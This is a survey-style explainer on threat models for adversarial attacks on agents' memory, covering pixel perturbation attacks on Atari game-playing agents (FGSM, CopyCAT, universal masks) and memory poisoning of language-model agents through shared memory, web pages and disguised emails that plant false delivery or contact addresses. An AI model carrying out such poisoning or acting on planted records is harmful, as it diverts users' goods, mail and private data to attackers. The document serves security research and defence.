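# Adversarial attacks on agents' stored observations and internal memory: threat models and their assumptions

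## What does an agent store, and what must a threat model say about an attack on it?

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information from its environment and chooses an action, which partly determines the information it receives next. A program that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a large language model assistant that reads its user's email and orders things online. Both act partly on stored information. The game player uses the last few frames of video and the assistant uses notes from earlier conversations, so an attacker who can falsify the frames or the notes can change what the program does next.

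Research on attacks against agents' stored observations and memory began with game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Much of it now concerns language-model agents, which keep written records about the people they work for. In both fields, researchers disagree about how much access a real attacker would have to an agent. Their disagreement can be hard to follow because they use "memory", "state" and "black-box" to mean different things, so this section defines those terms first.

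### Observation and agent state

At each step t the environment delivers an observation, oₜ: a video frame, a sensor reading, the text that a tool returns. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. In many agents the policy does not act on oₜ directly. The agent first combines the new observation with older ones, and the result, the agent state sₜ, is what the policy receives. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, write this as

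sₜ = f(oₜ, o₁:ₜ₋₁)

where o₁:ₜ₋₁ is the sequence of all earlier observations and f is whatever procedure the agent uses to combine them. The agent has to keep something from the past for f to work on, so the formula already implies a store.

Textbooks also use "state" for the true condition of the environment, which the agent usually cannot see in full. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard formalism for this, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment moves from one true state to another, and the agent receives an observation that reveals part of the true state. The agent then updates its estimate of the true state using its previous estimate, its last action and the new observation. The agent state serves as that estimate.

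For security, the important difference between an observation and the agent state is where each is located. An observation passes from the environment to the agent, so an outsider may be able to alter it, for instance by doctoring a camera feed. The agent state exists only inside the program. Hussenot and colleagues use this difference to criticise earlier attacks on game-playing agents, which altered the agent state and so assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory.

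### Five places to store the past

The simplest store is the frame stack. An agent that plays Atari 2600 games with DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, takes the last four frames as its state, so that f(oₜ, o₁:ₜ₋₁) = [oₜ, oₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₂, oₜ₋₃]. It needs more than one frame because a single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Each new frame replaces the oldest, so a false frame that arrives as an observation affects only four decisions unless the attacker supplies another.

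Other agents carry a recurrent hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at each step from its previous value and the new observation. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the systems that reached professional level at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, used recurrent networks. The list has a fixed length however long the game lasts, and no part of it can be read as a record of one past frame. An old observation may fade within a few steps or leave a trace for the whole game. Language-model systems can also store memory this way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one, MemT-1.0, in which each memory update changes a recurrent matrix while the learned weights stay fixed. To correct a single fact in such a store, an engineer needs evidence of which updates affect later recall of that fact.

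The replay buffer serves learning. It holds records of past states, actions, rewards and next states, and the training procedure draws batches of them to adjust the network's weights. In value-based methods such as DQN, training minimises

L(θ) = E[(yₜ − Q(sₜ, aₜ; θ))²], averaged over records from the buffer D.

Here Q is the network's estimate of the future reward if the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, θ is the network's weights, and yₜ is the target value towards which training pushes the estimate. A tampered record in D affects the agent's actions only later, after training on it shifts θ, and the shift can remain after someone deletes the record.

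A language-model agent's context window is the text that the model can take in at once. It typically contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any tool outputs and whatever the agent has retrieved from its notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model processes all of this as one flat sequence, with no structural distinction between instructions and data. The context window is the agent's closest equivalent to the agent state in the formula above, and its contents are lost when the session ends. Lin and colleagues observe that a larger window helps recall within a session but does not by itself carry anything into the next one.

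Long-term memory does carry over. Dash and colleagues divide it into facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures, which are lists of steps the agent loads and follows when a task seems to match. They rate procedures as the higher-impact target because a procedure directly governs what the agent executes. Products store long-term memory in quite different forms, such as a database of short facts or a graph of linked notes.

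### The update and the retrieval

Text moves from the context window into long-term memory when the agent saves something, and back again when the agent looks something up. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on this traffic, describe it with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The index t now counts sessions, where a session is one task from request to final answer. Mₜ is everything in memory after session t, and M₀ is empty. τₜ is the record of the session: the user's prompt xₜ, then each action the agent took and the observation it returned, then the final response rₜ. U is the update, which covers any extracting, summarising, merging or linking that the memory system performs. ρ is the retrieval procedure, which selects the part of the old memory that seems relevant to xₜ. The agent places that part, cₜ, alongside the request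 before the model starts to reason.

τₜ includes the agent's observations, so if the agent opened a web page during the session, U processes text written by that page's author. Because cₜ draws on Mₜ₋₁, a false record stored in session 5 can be retrieved in session 6 at the earliest. During session 5, the same content can still do harm from the context window. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Real products do not fit the equations this neatly. In some, the model calls a memory tool in the middle of a conversation, while in others a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep.

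The game-playing agent's f adds every frame to the frame stack, whereas U is selective, and a language model often does the selecting. An attacker who controls one observation is therefore certain of a place in the frame stack for four steps. A place in long-term memory is uncertain but has no fixed expiry. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such memories, contrasts them with the document collections that companies give their chatbots to search. People curate those collections, while the agent itself writes to its memory continuously, and nearly every interaction produces a new entry.

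Retrieval commonly works by similarity. The system converts the user's request and each stored record into vectors, measures the angle between the request's vector and each record's, and returns the k records whose vectors are closest in direction to the request's. A false record therefore has no effect unless a future request resembles it closely enough to retrieve it.

### Six items of a threat model

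A threat model describes what an attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. Papers organise their threat models in different ways. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), for example, uses the headings assets, actors, goals, capabilities and attack surface. Six items are enough to describe attacks on stored observations and memory.

1. The store attacked, which is one of the five above. "The agent's memory" is too vague, since an altered frame stack and an altered replay buffer do their damage at different times and by different mechanisms.

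2. Read or write access. Read access lets the attacker inspect the agent's weights, state or memory. Write access lets the attacker change what the agent has already stored. Hussenot and colleagues give their attacker the first without the second. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give neither: their attacker cannot see the weights, the system prompt or the user's memories, cannot edit those memories, and is absent from the later conversation in which a false one takes effect.

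3. The route of entry, such as a database login, a chat request, an email or a camera image. An attacker without write access depends on this item most, because some part of the agent has to do the writing.

4. The attacker's knowledge, of the model and also of the victim. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, separate insiders (employees, contractors, vendors) from outsiders. Both send the same kind of disguised message and neither can touch the memory store. The insider knows colleagues' names and current projects, so the message is more convincing.

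5. Timing. An attack may come while the agent is learning or while it is in use, and with long-term memory the write and its effect can lie weeks apart. Attackers on game-playing agents may also choose their steps. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) formalises this with an indicator that marks an observation as vulnerable or not, and the attacker leaves the rest alone.

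6. The goal and its limits. The goal may be a general collapse in performance or one particular action. Torres and colleagues list four goals for attacks on office assistants: wrong outputs, disclosure of private information, covert transmission of the user's activities to an outsider, and actions beyond the agent's remit. The limits say how much the attacker may change, how often, and how visibly.

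The terms "white-box" and "black-box" apply only to the fourth item. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute how each input value pushes the policy towards one action or another. A black-box attacker can only use the system from outside. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that owners generally keep trained models private, and describes how an attacker can get around this by training an imitation of the target's policy to work from.

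The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different levels of knowledge and access. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), the black-box attacker has the training environment, for instance the game simulator, and lacks only the random starting point of the target's training and perhaps the name of its learning algorithm. The black-box attacker of Dash and colleagues knows neither the model nor the contents of its memory, and works from public documentation and trial and error. An attacker with the simulator has a considerable advantage, because they can train a stand-in for the target and practice attacks on it.

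An attacker's knowledge and write access also vary independently. The attacker in *CopyCAT* knows every weight in the network but cannot alter any stored frame. Someone who has broken into a memory database can alter every record without knowing which language model will read them.

The perturbation budget, ε, belongs to the sixth item and applies to numerical inputs such as images. The 2022 paper on observation attacks writes the set of permitted altered observations as

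B(oₜ) = {ôₜ : ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖ < ε}

where ôₜ is the altered observation and the double bars measure the size of the change. Under the measure that Hussenot and colleagues use for their hard limit, ε bounds the change to any single value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4 keeps every pixel within four brightness levels of the truth, which a person would struggle to notice. The number alone does not fix how strong the attack is. At the same ε, an attacker who may rewrite all four stacked frames controls four times as many values as one who can alter only the newest.

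Text has no obvious equivalent of ε. Even an edit as small as changing one digit of a house number sends a parcel to the wrong house. Studies of memory poisoning (placing false or malicious records in long-term memory so that they affect later behaviour) therefore limit the attacker in other ways. The attacker in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* may send as many queries as the service's rate limits allow. Yang and colleagues allow their attacker to add text only once, to a single tool result.

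### One false address, three attackers

Suppose a firm uses an assistant to order office equipment, and the assistant's long-term memory contains a record that wrongly gives the firm's delivery address as a flat across town. When an employee asks for six laptops, the retrieval step returns the record because it concerns deliveries, and the assistant has the laptops sent to the flat. The record could have come from someone who hacked the database, from another user's request, or from a web page the assistant read.

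| | Hacked database | Another user's request | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store attacked | Long-term memory | Long-term memory, shared between users | Long-term memory |
| Access | Write, and probably read | Neither | Neither |
| Route of entry | A stolen database login | The ordinary chat interface | A page the agent reads during a task |
| Knowledge | The format of the records; perhaps nothing about the model | How the assistant responds to requests | Public documentation, perhaps the firm's name |
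| Timing | Any time, including between sessions | In the attacker's own session, before the victim's order | In the victim's session, with the effect in a later one |
| Goal and limits | Divert the goods without alerting whoever checks the database | Divert the goods within rate limits, using requests that look normal | Divert the goods, with no control over whether the agent opens the page or saves the claim |

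The database intruder writes to M directly and bypasses U. The intruder doesn't need the model to save the false address, and can also delete the true one. Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should include such an intruder. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that attackers often have no privileged access to the memory bank. Torres and colleagues exclude the intruder by assuming that the memory infrastructure fully resists outside tampering.

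The other user has an account but no special privileges. This attack requires the assistant to keep one memory for all users. If each employee had a separate store, the false address would be saved in the attacker's own memory and misdirect only the attacker's parcels, unless the attacker hijacked a colleague's account. Dong and colleagues state shared memory as their only assumption about the system and argue that it is common in existing agent frameworks. Dash and colleagues leave it out of scope.

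The attacker who writes the web page has no account. The attacker claims on the page that the firm has moved, the agent reads this while doing some task, and the agent's own update procedure saves the claim. Torres and colleagues study a similar attack that arrives by email. A message falsely announces that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent stores the new address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the mail goes to the attacker. Of the three attackers, this one has the least access and needs the most steps to go right.

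The text of a stored record doesn't show which of these people put it there. Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. But each attacker calls for a different remedy. Changing the database password shuts out the intruder but does not stop an attack through the web page. Giving each employee a separate memory protects against the other user, though the database remains as exposed as before.

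### What a success rate measures

Most papers summarise an attack by its success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, but studies define that goal differently. Hussenot and colleagues count every time step as a trial, and the attack succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted at that step. This rate can be above zero even without an attack, because the agent's policy and the attacker's preferred policy sometimes choose the same action. They also warn that a high rate does not guarantee that the agent's overall behaviour matches the attacker's plan, so they compare game scores as well.

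Studies of long-term memory differ in which stage an attack must reach to count as successful. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, and report an average success rate of 50.46% across two agent systems. Dong and colleagues report separate success rates for getting malicious records into memory (98.2%) and for eliciting the intended harmful reasoning (76.8%). Yang and colleagues point out that the standard success rate covers only the session in which the malicious text arrives, and they measure the text's effect on later sessions separately.

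Attack success rates are also hard to compare when they have different denominators. Pulipaka and colleagues require three things of a complete attack: the system writes the false memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. They test these stages separately because a model that rarely stores the false memory would leave too few cases for studying the later stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 false memories in the 200 samples that target agent actions, so the complete attack could have worked in at most 7.5% of those cases. The paper's abstract gives 60–89% as the share of successful retrievals that led to the attacker's intended action, but its introduction gives the same range for retrieval. Lin and colleagues report that another attack, InjecMEM, succeeds in 76.6% of cases in which the system retrieved the poisoned record, and in 35.6% when failed retrievals are also counted.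 If both figures describe the same trials, retrieval worked slightly less than half the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two such rates can be compared. They study jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but their reasoning applies here too. A success rate estimates a probability, and the threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker draws from, and under what conditions the attacker works. If two threat models differ, their rates estimate different quantities, and a larger sample will not make them comparable. In one published comparison they examine, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the established one had a single response.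 An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

Two systems with the same true probability of failure can have different measured rates if the judge, the person or program that marks each trial as a success or failure, makes different errors on each system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

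Threat models for attacks on memory usually differ most in the access they assume. Lin and colleagues list a success rate of 80% or more for AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that requires write access to the agent's stored records, and the 35.6% above for InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction. They caution that such figures are not directly comparable. AgentPoison's higher figure does not show that it is the greater danger, because it measures what happens after the attacker has obtained write access, not how often attackers obtain it. In the delivery-address case, the database intruder's success rate would exclude the chance of breaking in, and the web page's would exclude the chance that the agent ever visits the page. Comparisons are more reliable when researchers hold the threat model fixed and vary one other thing, as Yang and colleagues do when they test the same kind of attacker against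 five different memory systems.

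## Why do some attacks on game-playing agents require rewriting stored frames?

The first attacks on game-playing agents took a method for fooling image classifiers, which receive a single image, and applied it to the policy's entire input. For an Atari agent, that input is a stack of four frames, three of which are already in the agent's memory when the attacker works out what to change. The attack therefore requires write access to that memory, a requirement that the 2017 papers introducing the attack do not discuss.

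### The fast gradient sign method

The borrowed method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wanted to explain why changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. They start with a linear function, g(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the output changes by w·η. If no single value may change by more than ε, the attacker increases the output most by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε, which gives η = ε·sign(w).

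The output moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each input value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. With ε = 0.001, m = 0.1 and n = 28,224, each change contributes only 0.0001 on average, but together they shift the output by about 2.8. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

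A neural network is not linear as a whole. Over a small enough change it often behaves almost linearly, partly because engineers choose components that do so, as these are easier to train. The attacker can therefore replace w with the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the correct answer, and J the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The attacker runs the network on x, computes J, and works backwards through the network to find how J changes with each input value. They use only the sign of each change, moving every input value by ε in the direction that increases J. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits.

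### The attacks of 2017

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Sandy Huang and four colleagues applied FGSM to Atari agents. FGSM needs a correct answer y, which a game does not supply, so they used the action the policy rated highest, assuming that a trained policy plays well. The perturbation pushes the policy away from that action but not towards any particular alternative. DQN needed an extra step because it always picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is almost always zero. The researchers therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack, but did not change how the agent chose its actions.

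They trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten runs. In many cases, perturbations with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most susceptible. Perturbations computed on a separately trained stand-in policy also lowered scores, but by less if the stand-in had been trained with a different algorithm.

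Huang and colleagues also tried a budget that limits the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Under this budget, the attacker alters a few pixels by a large amount, and these attacks caused the biggest drops in score for the same ε. In one Pong example, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that an attacker who strikes at every step is more likely to be caught, and that many of those strikes are pointless. A Pong agent loses nothing by moving the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen. They measured how much a moment matters by the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions:

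c(sₜ) = maxₐ π(sₜ, a) − minₐ π(sₜ, a)

where π(sₜ, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. Their attacker strikes only when c(sₜ) reaches a chosen threshold, and uses a slower optimisation method in place of FGSM to push the agent towards its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps on average did as much damage as attacking all of them. In a second attack, they lured the agent towards a chosen game position by predicting future video frames and planning a sequence of actions to get there. This worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, for positions less than 40 steps away.

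An attacker who perturbs fewer steps still needs the same access at each one. Lin and colleagues write the altered state as sₜ + bₜδₜ, where δₜ is the perturbation and bₜ is 1 on attacked steps and 0 on the rest. The state sₜ contains four frames, so an attacked step still involves three old ones. Under this formula, the state is also clean again at the next unattacked step, even though three of the frames just altered would normally still be in the stack. A real attacker would have to restore those frames or alter a temporary copy of the stack on its way into the network, and both require working inside the agent's software.

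### What an attacker on the camera can reach

The policy's input is a stack of four 84 × 84 frames, or 28,224 values. An attacker who can alter only the camera feed controls the newest frame, which has 7,056 of those values. The effect on the other three frames depends on how the agent builds its stack.

In many agents the stack slides forward by one frame at a time. Frame 10 then takes part in four decisions:

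| Step | Frames in the stack | Can alter on arrival | Must rewrite in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 11 | 8, 9, 10 |
| 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 12 | 9, 10, 11 |
| 13 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 13 | 10, 11, 12 |

FGSM computes a new gradient at every step. The gradient for frame 10's pixels generally changes each time, because the frame has moved to a different position in the stack and has different neighbours. The attacker therefore has to perturb frame 10 four times, three of them after the agent has stored the frame.

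Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin point out in their workshop paper *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that this can also exceed the perturbation budget. If the attacker adds each new perturbation to the already altered copy, a pixel can end up as much as 4ε from its true value. To stay within ε, the attacker has to keep a clean copy of every frame and start from it each time.

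Other agents use stacks that do not overlap. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe one that collects four frames, chooses an action, and repeats that action while collecting the next four. Each frame belongs to only one stack, so changes cannot accumulate. But the attacker needs all four frames to compute the gradient, and by the time the fourth arrives, the agent has already stored the first three unaltered. A faster computer would not solve this. FGSM took about 1.3 milliseconds against their DQN agent on Pong, well within the roughly 16 milliseconds available, but three of the four frames had already been stored.

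An attacker can avoid rewriting stored frames by computing the gradient for the newest frame alone and changing only that frame. In the linear example above, this would cut the change in the output to about a quarter if the weights are similar in size across the four frames. The attacker also doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for every frame. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked a Pong agent by altering single 42 × 42 frames. Their attack worked as well when they computed a perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between as when they computed a new one each time. It had much less effect when they altered only every tenth frame.

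### The objection to write access

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin objected first in the workshop paper and then in *CopyCAT*, which presents an attack that only alters incoming observations. They concede that altering the whole state might seem reasonable when the attacker already knows the network's weights, but point out that it also requires changing the agent's memory. In *CopyCAT*, they call the assumption of write access "too strong in realistic settings" and add that it puts the attacker in the wrong place, since the system is most vulnerable at its interface with the environment.

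That last claim is asserted without evidence from real intrusions. It is plausible for a robot or a car, where anyone nearby can put something in front of the camera but altering the memory requires breaking into the computer. It is less obvious for an agent in a data centre that receives its observations over an encrypted connection, because someone with a stolen administrator's password might find the memory easier to reach than the incoming data.

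Hussenot and colleagues also say that computing a new perturbation at every step is not feasible in real time. This objection is weaker, at least against FGSM, because later in the same paper they accept a version of FGSM as fast enough to compare with their own attack, and Tekgul and Marchal's timings support this. The objection is stronger against the slower optimisation method that Lin and colleagues used.

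The experiments also support the critics by showing that an attacker can do serious damage without rewriting stored frames. In the workshop paper, Hussenot and colleagues altered only the newest frame and more than halved the Space Invaders scores of two kinds of agent. Tekgul and Marchal compared several attacks on three Atari games and found that FGSM, which rewrites memory, was the most effective. At ε = 0.01, however, perturbations prepared in advance and added to arriving frames also destroyed the agent's performance in almost every case. Rewriting memory gave the attacker an advantage mainly when ε was smaller.

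Tekgul and Marchal argue that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory has no need to compute small perturbations, because they can ruin the agent's performance by simply overwriting the memory. For example, the attacker could fill a Pong agent's stack with frames from a moment when the right move was the opposite one. If they can also change the rest of the program, they could ignore the frames and replace the chosen action. The argument seems right for an attacker with unrestricted write access.

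### Partial access, concealment and worst cases

The argument is weaker if the attacker has to stay hidden. Tekgul and Marchal require their attacker to evade detection, and they rule out swapping one video frame for another because it is easy to notice. Swapping frames in memory carries a similar risk, so a small perturbation could still be useful to the attacker. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly criticizes earlier attacks for using many aimless perturbations, which take effort and are easy for the agent to detect.

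Whether a small perturbation hides the attack depends on what the defender checks. A person or program looking for odd images may miss a change of size ε. A checksum, a short code computed from the stored data, will almost certainly reveal any change to a frame unless the attacker can also alter the checksum.

Partial write access is another exception. Suppose a software fault lets an attacker change only a few hundred of the 28,224 stored values. That is too few to install a convincing false scene, so the attacker has to work out which values matter most. The fake ball in Pong suggests that a few well-chosen pixels can be enough. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) concerns a similarly restricted attacker, who changes a small number of pixels in selected frames and sees only the policy's inputs and outputs. Neither the 2017 papers nor their critics describe a real software fault of this kind.

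Researchers may also assume a very strong attacker to find out how badly an agent could perform. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats attacks partly as a way to assess robustness and look for the worst reward an agent could get. An attack can serve this purpose even if nobody could carry it out. Goodfellow and colleagues had already perturbed a network's hidden layers during training, which an outsider normally could not do.

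An attacker who can rewrite all four frames can make any change to the newest frame that the camera attacker can. So an agent that provably keeps its score against this stronger attacker also keeps it against the camera attacker with the same ε.

But FGSM cannot provide that proof, because it uses a rough approximation to look for one harmful perturbation, and a better method might succeed where it fails. A successful attack on all four frames also does not show that an attacker with access only to the camera would succeed.

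Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do give a proof. Their agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before acting on it. Let p be the probability that this noisy agent reaches a given score when nobody attacks it, and let B be the attacker's budget for the whole game. Under attack, the probability is still at least

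Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the agent wins 90% of rounds without an attacker, and B is half of σ, it wins at least 78% whatever the attacker does within the budget. In Pong, the guaranteed score was higher than the score of an ordinary agent under an actual attack. That guarantee covers a single round of about 100 steps, and the method does not scale well to a full game.

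Even in this worst-case analysis, Kumar and colleagues do not let the attacker rewrite stored frames. The attacker may alter each frame once, when it arrives, and cannot change it again while the agent uses it. They call this restriction realistic because an attacker who can affect observations cannot necessarily affect the agent's memory of them. Their guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who gives a stored frame a new perturbation at every step. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also seeks a guaranteed minimum reward, against an attacker who perturbs observations or actions. A researcher who wants a worst-case bound still has to choose what access to assume, and can assume that the attacker alters only incoming frames.

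### How realistic did the original papers claim to be?

The 2017 papers claimed very little about real attackers. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the "raw input perceived from the environment before it is passed to the policy". In their experiments, the policy's input was the four-frame stack, although this description suggests an attack on observations. They thought the work had significant implications for real-world use, and suggested that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car. Lin and colleagues give the similar example of paint on a traffic sign. Both groups based these suggestions on earlier work with image classifiers and ran their own experiments only in Atari games.

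An early paper, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), is more explicit about the attacker's position. It puts the attacker between the game and the agent, able to alter the pixels of any frame but not the score or the agent's parameters.

The paint examples fit the critics' threat model better than the accompanying experiments do. Paint reaches the agent through its camera, so an attacker can't use it to change a frame the agent has already stored. The critics are right that the experiments assumed an attacker with more access than the examples imply, though the examples were only speculation.

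The smallest perturbations are also lost in an ordinary 8-bit image, whichever frames the attacker alters. Such an image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 each step is about 0.004, and a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded to the nearest level. Huang and colleagues mention this as a sign of how hard their perturbations are to see. Because an 8-bit image of the same size cannot store these perturbations, the attacker would have to add them after the agent has converted the pixels to decimal numbers.

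The same difficulty affects some of the critics' own results. Hussenot and colleagues report in their workshop paper that scores fell by more than half with ε at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Where that limit applies to each pixel, it is a tenth of one brightness level. They describe keeping the altered values between 0 and 255 but do not mention rounding them to whole levels. An attack that changes only the newest frame can therefore still depend on access to the agent's software.

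## How much can an attacker do by altering only incoming observations?

An attacker who cannot rewrite stored frames can still alter each new frame before it reaches the agent. In Atari games, such changes have made an agent lose nearly every point and have let the attacker dictate almost all of its moves. In the strongest of these attacks, the attacker prepares a pattern in advance and only has to add it to incoming frames during the game. The agent's own software then stores the altered frames.

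### CopyCAT: one mask for each action

Hussenot and colleagues designed CopyCAT to control an agent's actions, not just make it play badly. The attacker has their own policy, called the target policy, and tries to make the victim take whatever action that policy would take. CopyCAT uses a set of masks, which are grids of small numbers the same size as a frame that the attacker adds to the frame's pixels. The attack has three steps.

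1. The attacker watches the agent play and saves 10,000 observations.

2. For each action a, the attacker uses read access to the network's weights to find a mask δₐ that makes the agent choose a, whatever the frame shows. They do this by maximising the average, over the saved observations, of

   log π(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, o₁:ₜ₋₁)) − α‖δₐ‖₂

   while keeping every value in the mask smaller than ε.

3. During the game, the target policy picks an action at each step. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame and passes the frame on to the agent.

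The logarithm grows as the agent becomes more likely to take action a. The term ‖δₐ‖₂ is the overall size of the mask, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes size. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would reward larger masks, but Hussenot and colleagues must have intended a minus sign. They describe the term as a way to make the attack less detectable and report that the attack succeeds more often as α decreases, both of which fit a penalty.

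The attacker does all the optimisation before the game and needs only one mask per action, because each mask is meant to work on any frame. With ε = 0.03, the mask that makes a Space Invaders agent do nothing had an overall size of 0.78, compared with 2.52 for a gradient attack on the same frame with the same ε.

The attack worked even though step 2 does not quite match the conditions of step 3. In step 2, the attacker optimises each mask on stacks in which only the newest frame is altered. In a real game, the three older frames also carry masks from earlier time steps, often meant for other actions.

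### Controlling actions and controlling behaviour

Hussenot and colleagues tested CopyCAT by trying to make DQN agents follow a policy trained with Rainbow, a later algorithm that scores higher than DQN on the three games they chose (Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid). A higher score under attack would therefore suggest that the attacker controlled the agent, since merely disrupting the agent would lower its score.

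CopyCAT made the agent take the target policy's action more than 99% of the time, and the agent's score rose to the target policy's level. The comparison attack was a version of the fast gradient method that computes a new perturbation at every step but alters only the newest frame. It controlled at most about 75% of actions on Space Invaders and did not raise the score to the target policy's level on any of the three games.

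A success rate of 75% overstates the attacker's control, because some of those actions were ones the agent would have taken anyway. In one of CopyCAT's weaker settings, even 85% was too low, and the score never reached the target. At that rate the agent departs from the target policy about once every seven steps, compared with about once every hundred at 99%. In Space Invaders, a single wrong step can put the player's cannon under a falling bomb, and the attacker cannot undo that by controlling the next six moves. The failures may also fall at the worst times, because an agent with a strong preference for one action is probably harder to push towards another, and strong preferences tend to occur when the choice matters.

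Controlling the agent required ε of at least 0.04. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be about ten of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. But Hussenot and colleagues keep the altered frames between 0 and 255, and on that scale rounding would remove a change of 0.04.

CopyCAT's advantage over the gradient method also depended on the victim, since the gradient method did at least as well against a DQN with random weights. Hussenot and colleagues also used 80 photographs to compute a single mask that made an image classifier label 88% of unseen photographs as tiger sharks, so such masks do not depend on Atari's simple graphics.

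### How altered frames enter the agent's memory

Tekgul and Marchal pursued the simpler goal of making the agent lose. Their attacker records one game, copies the agent's network, and keeps only the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker starts with a blank mask and goes through these states one at a time. Whenever the mask fails to change the agent's action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds it to the mask, and trims the result to stay within ε. The attacker aims for a mask that changes the agent's action in 95% of the states.

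They made two versions. UAP-S has four different masks, one for each position in the four-frame stack. UAP-O has a single mask for every frame. (UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation, a perturbation that works on many inputs.)

In both versions, the attacker adds a mask to each frame as it arrives, and the agent stores the altered frame as usual. After four frames, every frame in the stack has been altered, although the attacker never had write access to it. The gradient method cannot work this way because it needs the complete stack first.

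UAP-S requires the attacker to know which position each frame will occupy in the stack. That is feasible against Tekgul and Marchal's agent, whose stacks do not overlap. In a sliding stack, a mask made for one position would be in the wrong place for three decisions out of four. UAP-O avoids this problem and doesn't require the attacker to track frame positions.

Tekgul and Marchal also adapted OSFW, an attack from *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. OSFW averages gradients from the opening states of a game to produce a perturbation for the rest of that game. Their version, OSFW(U), computes the perturbation once from a recorded game and reuses it in later games.

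Pong runs at 60 frames a second, so the attacker has about 16.3 milliseconds to act on each frame, after allowing for the DQN agent's response time.

| Attack on the Pong DQN agent | Preparation before the game | Computation during the game | Average return at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 |
| FGSM | None | 1.3 ms at each step | −21.0 |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s, once per game | −20.0 |
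| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 |

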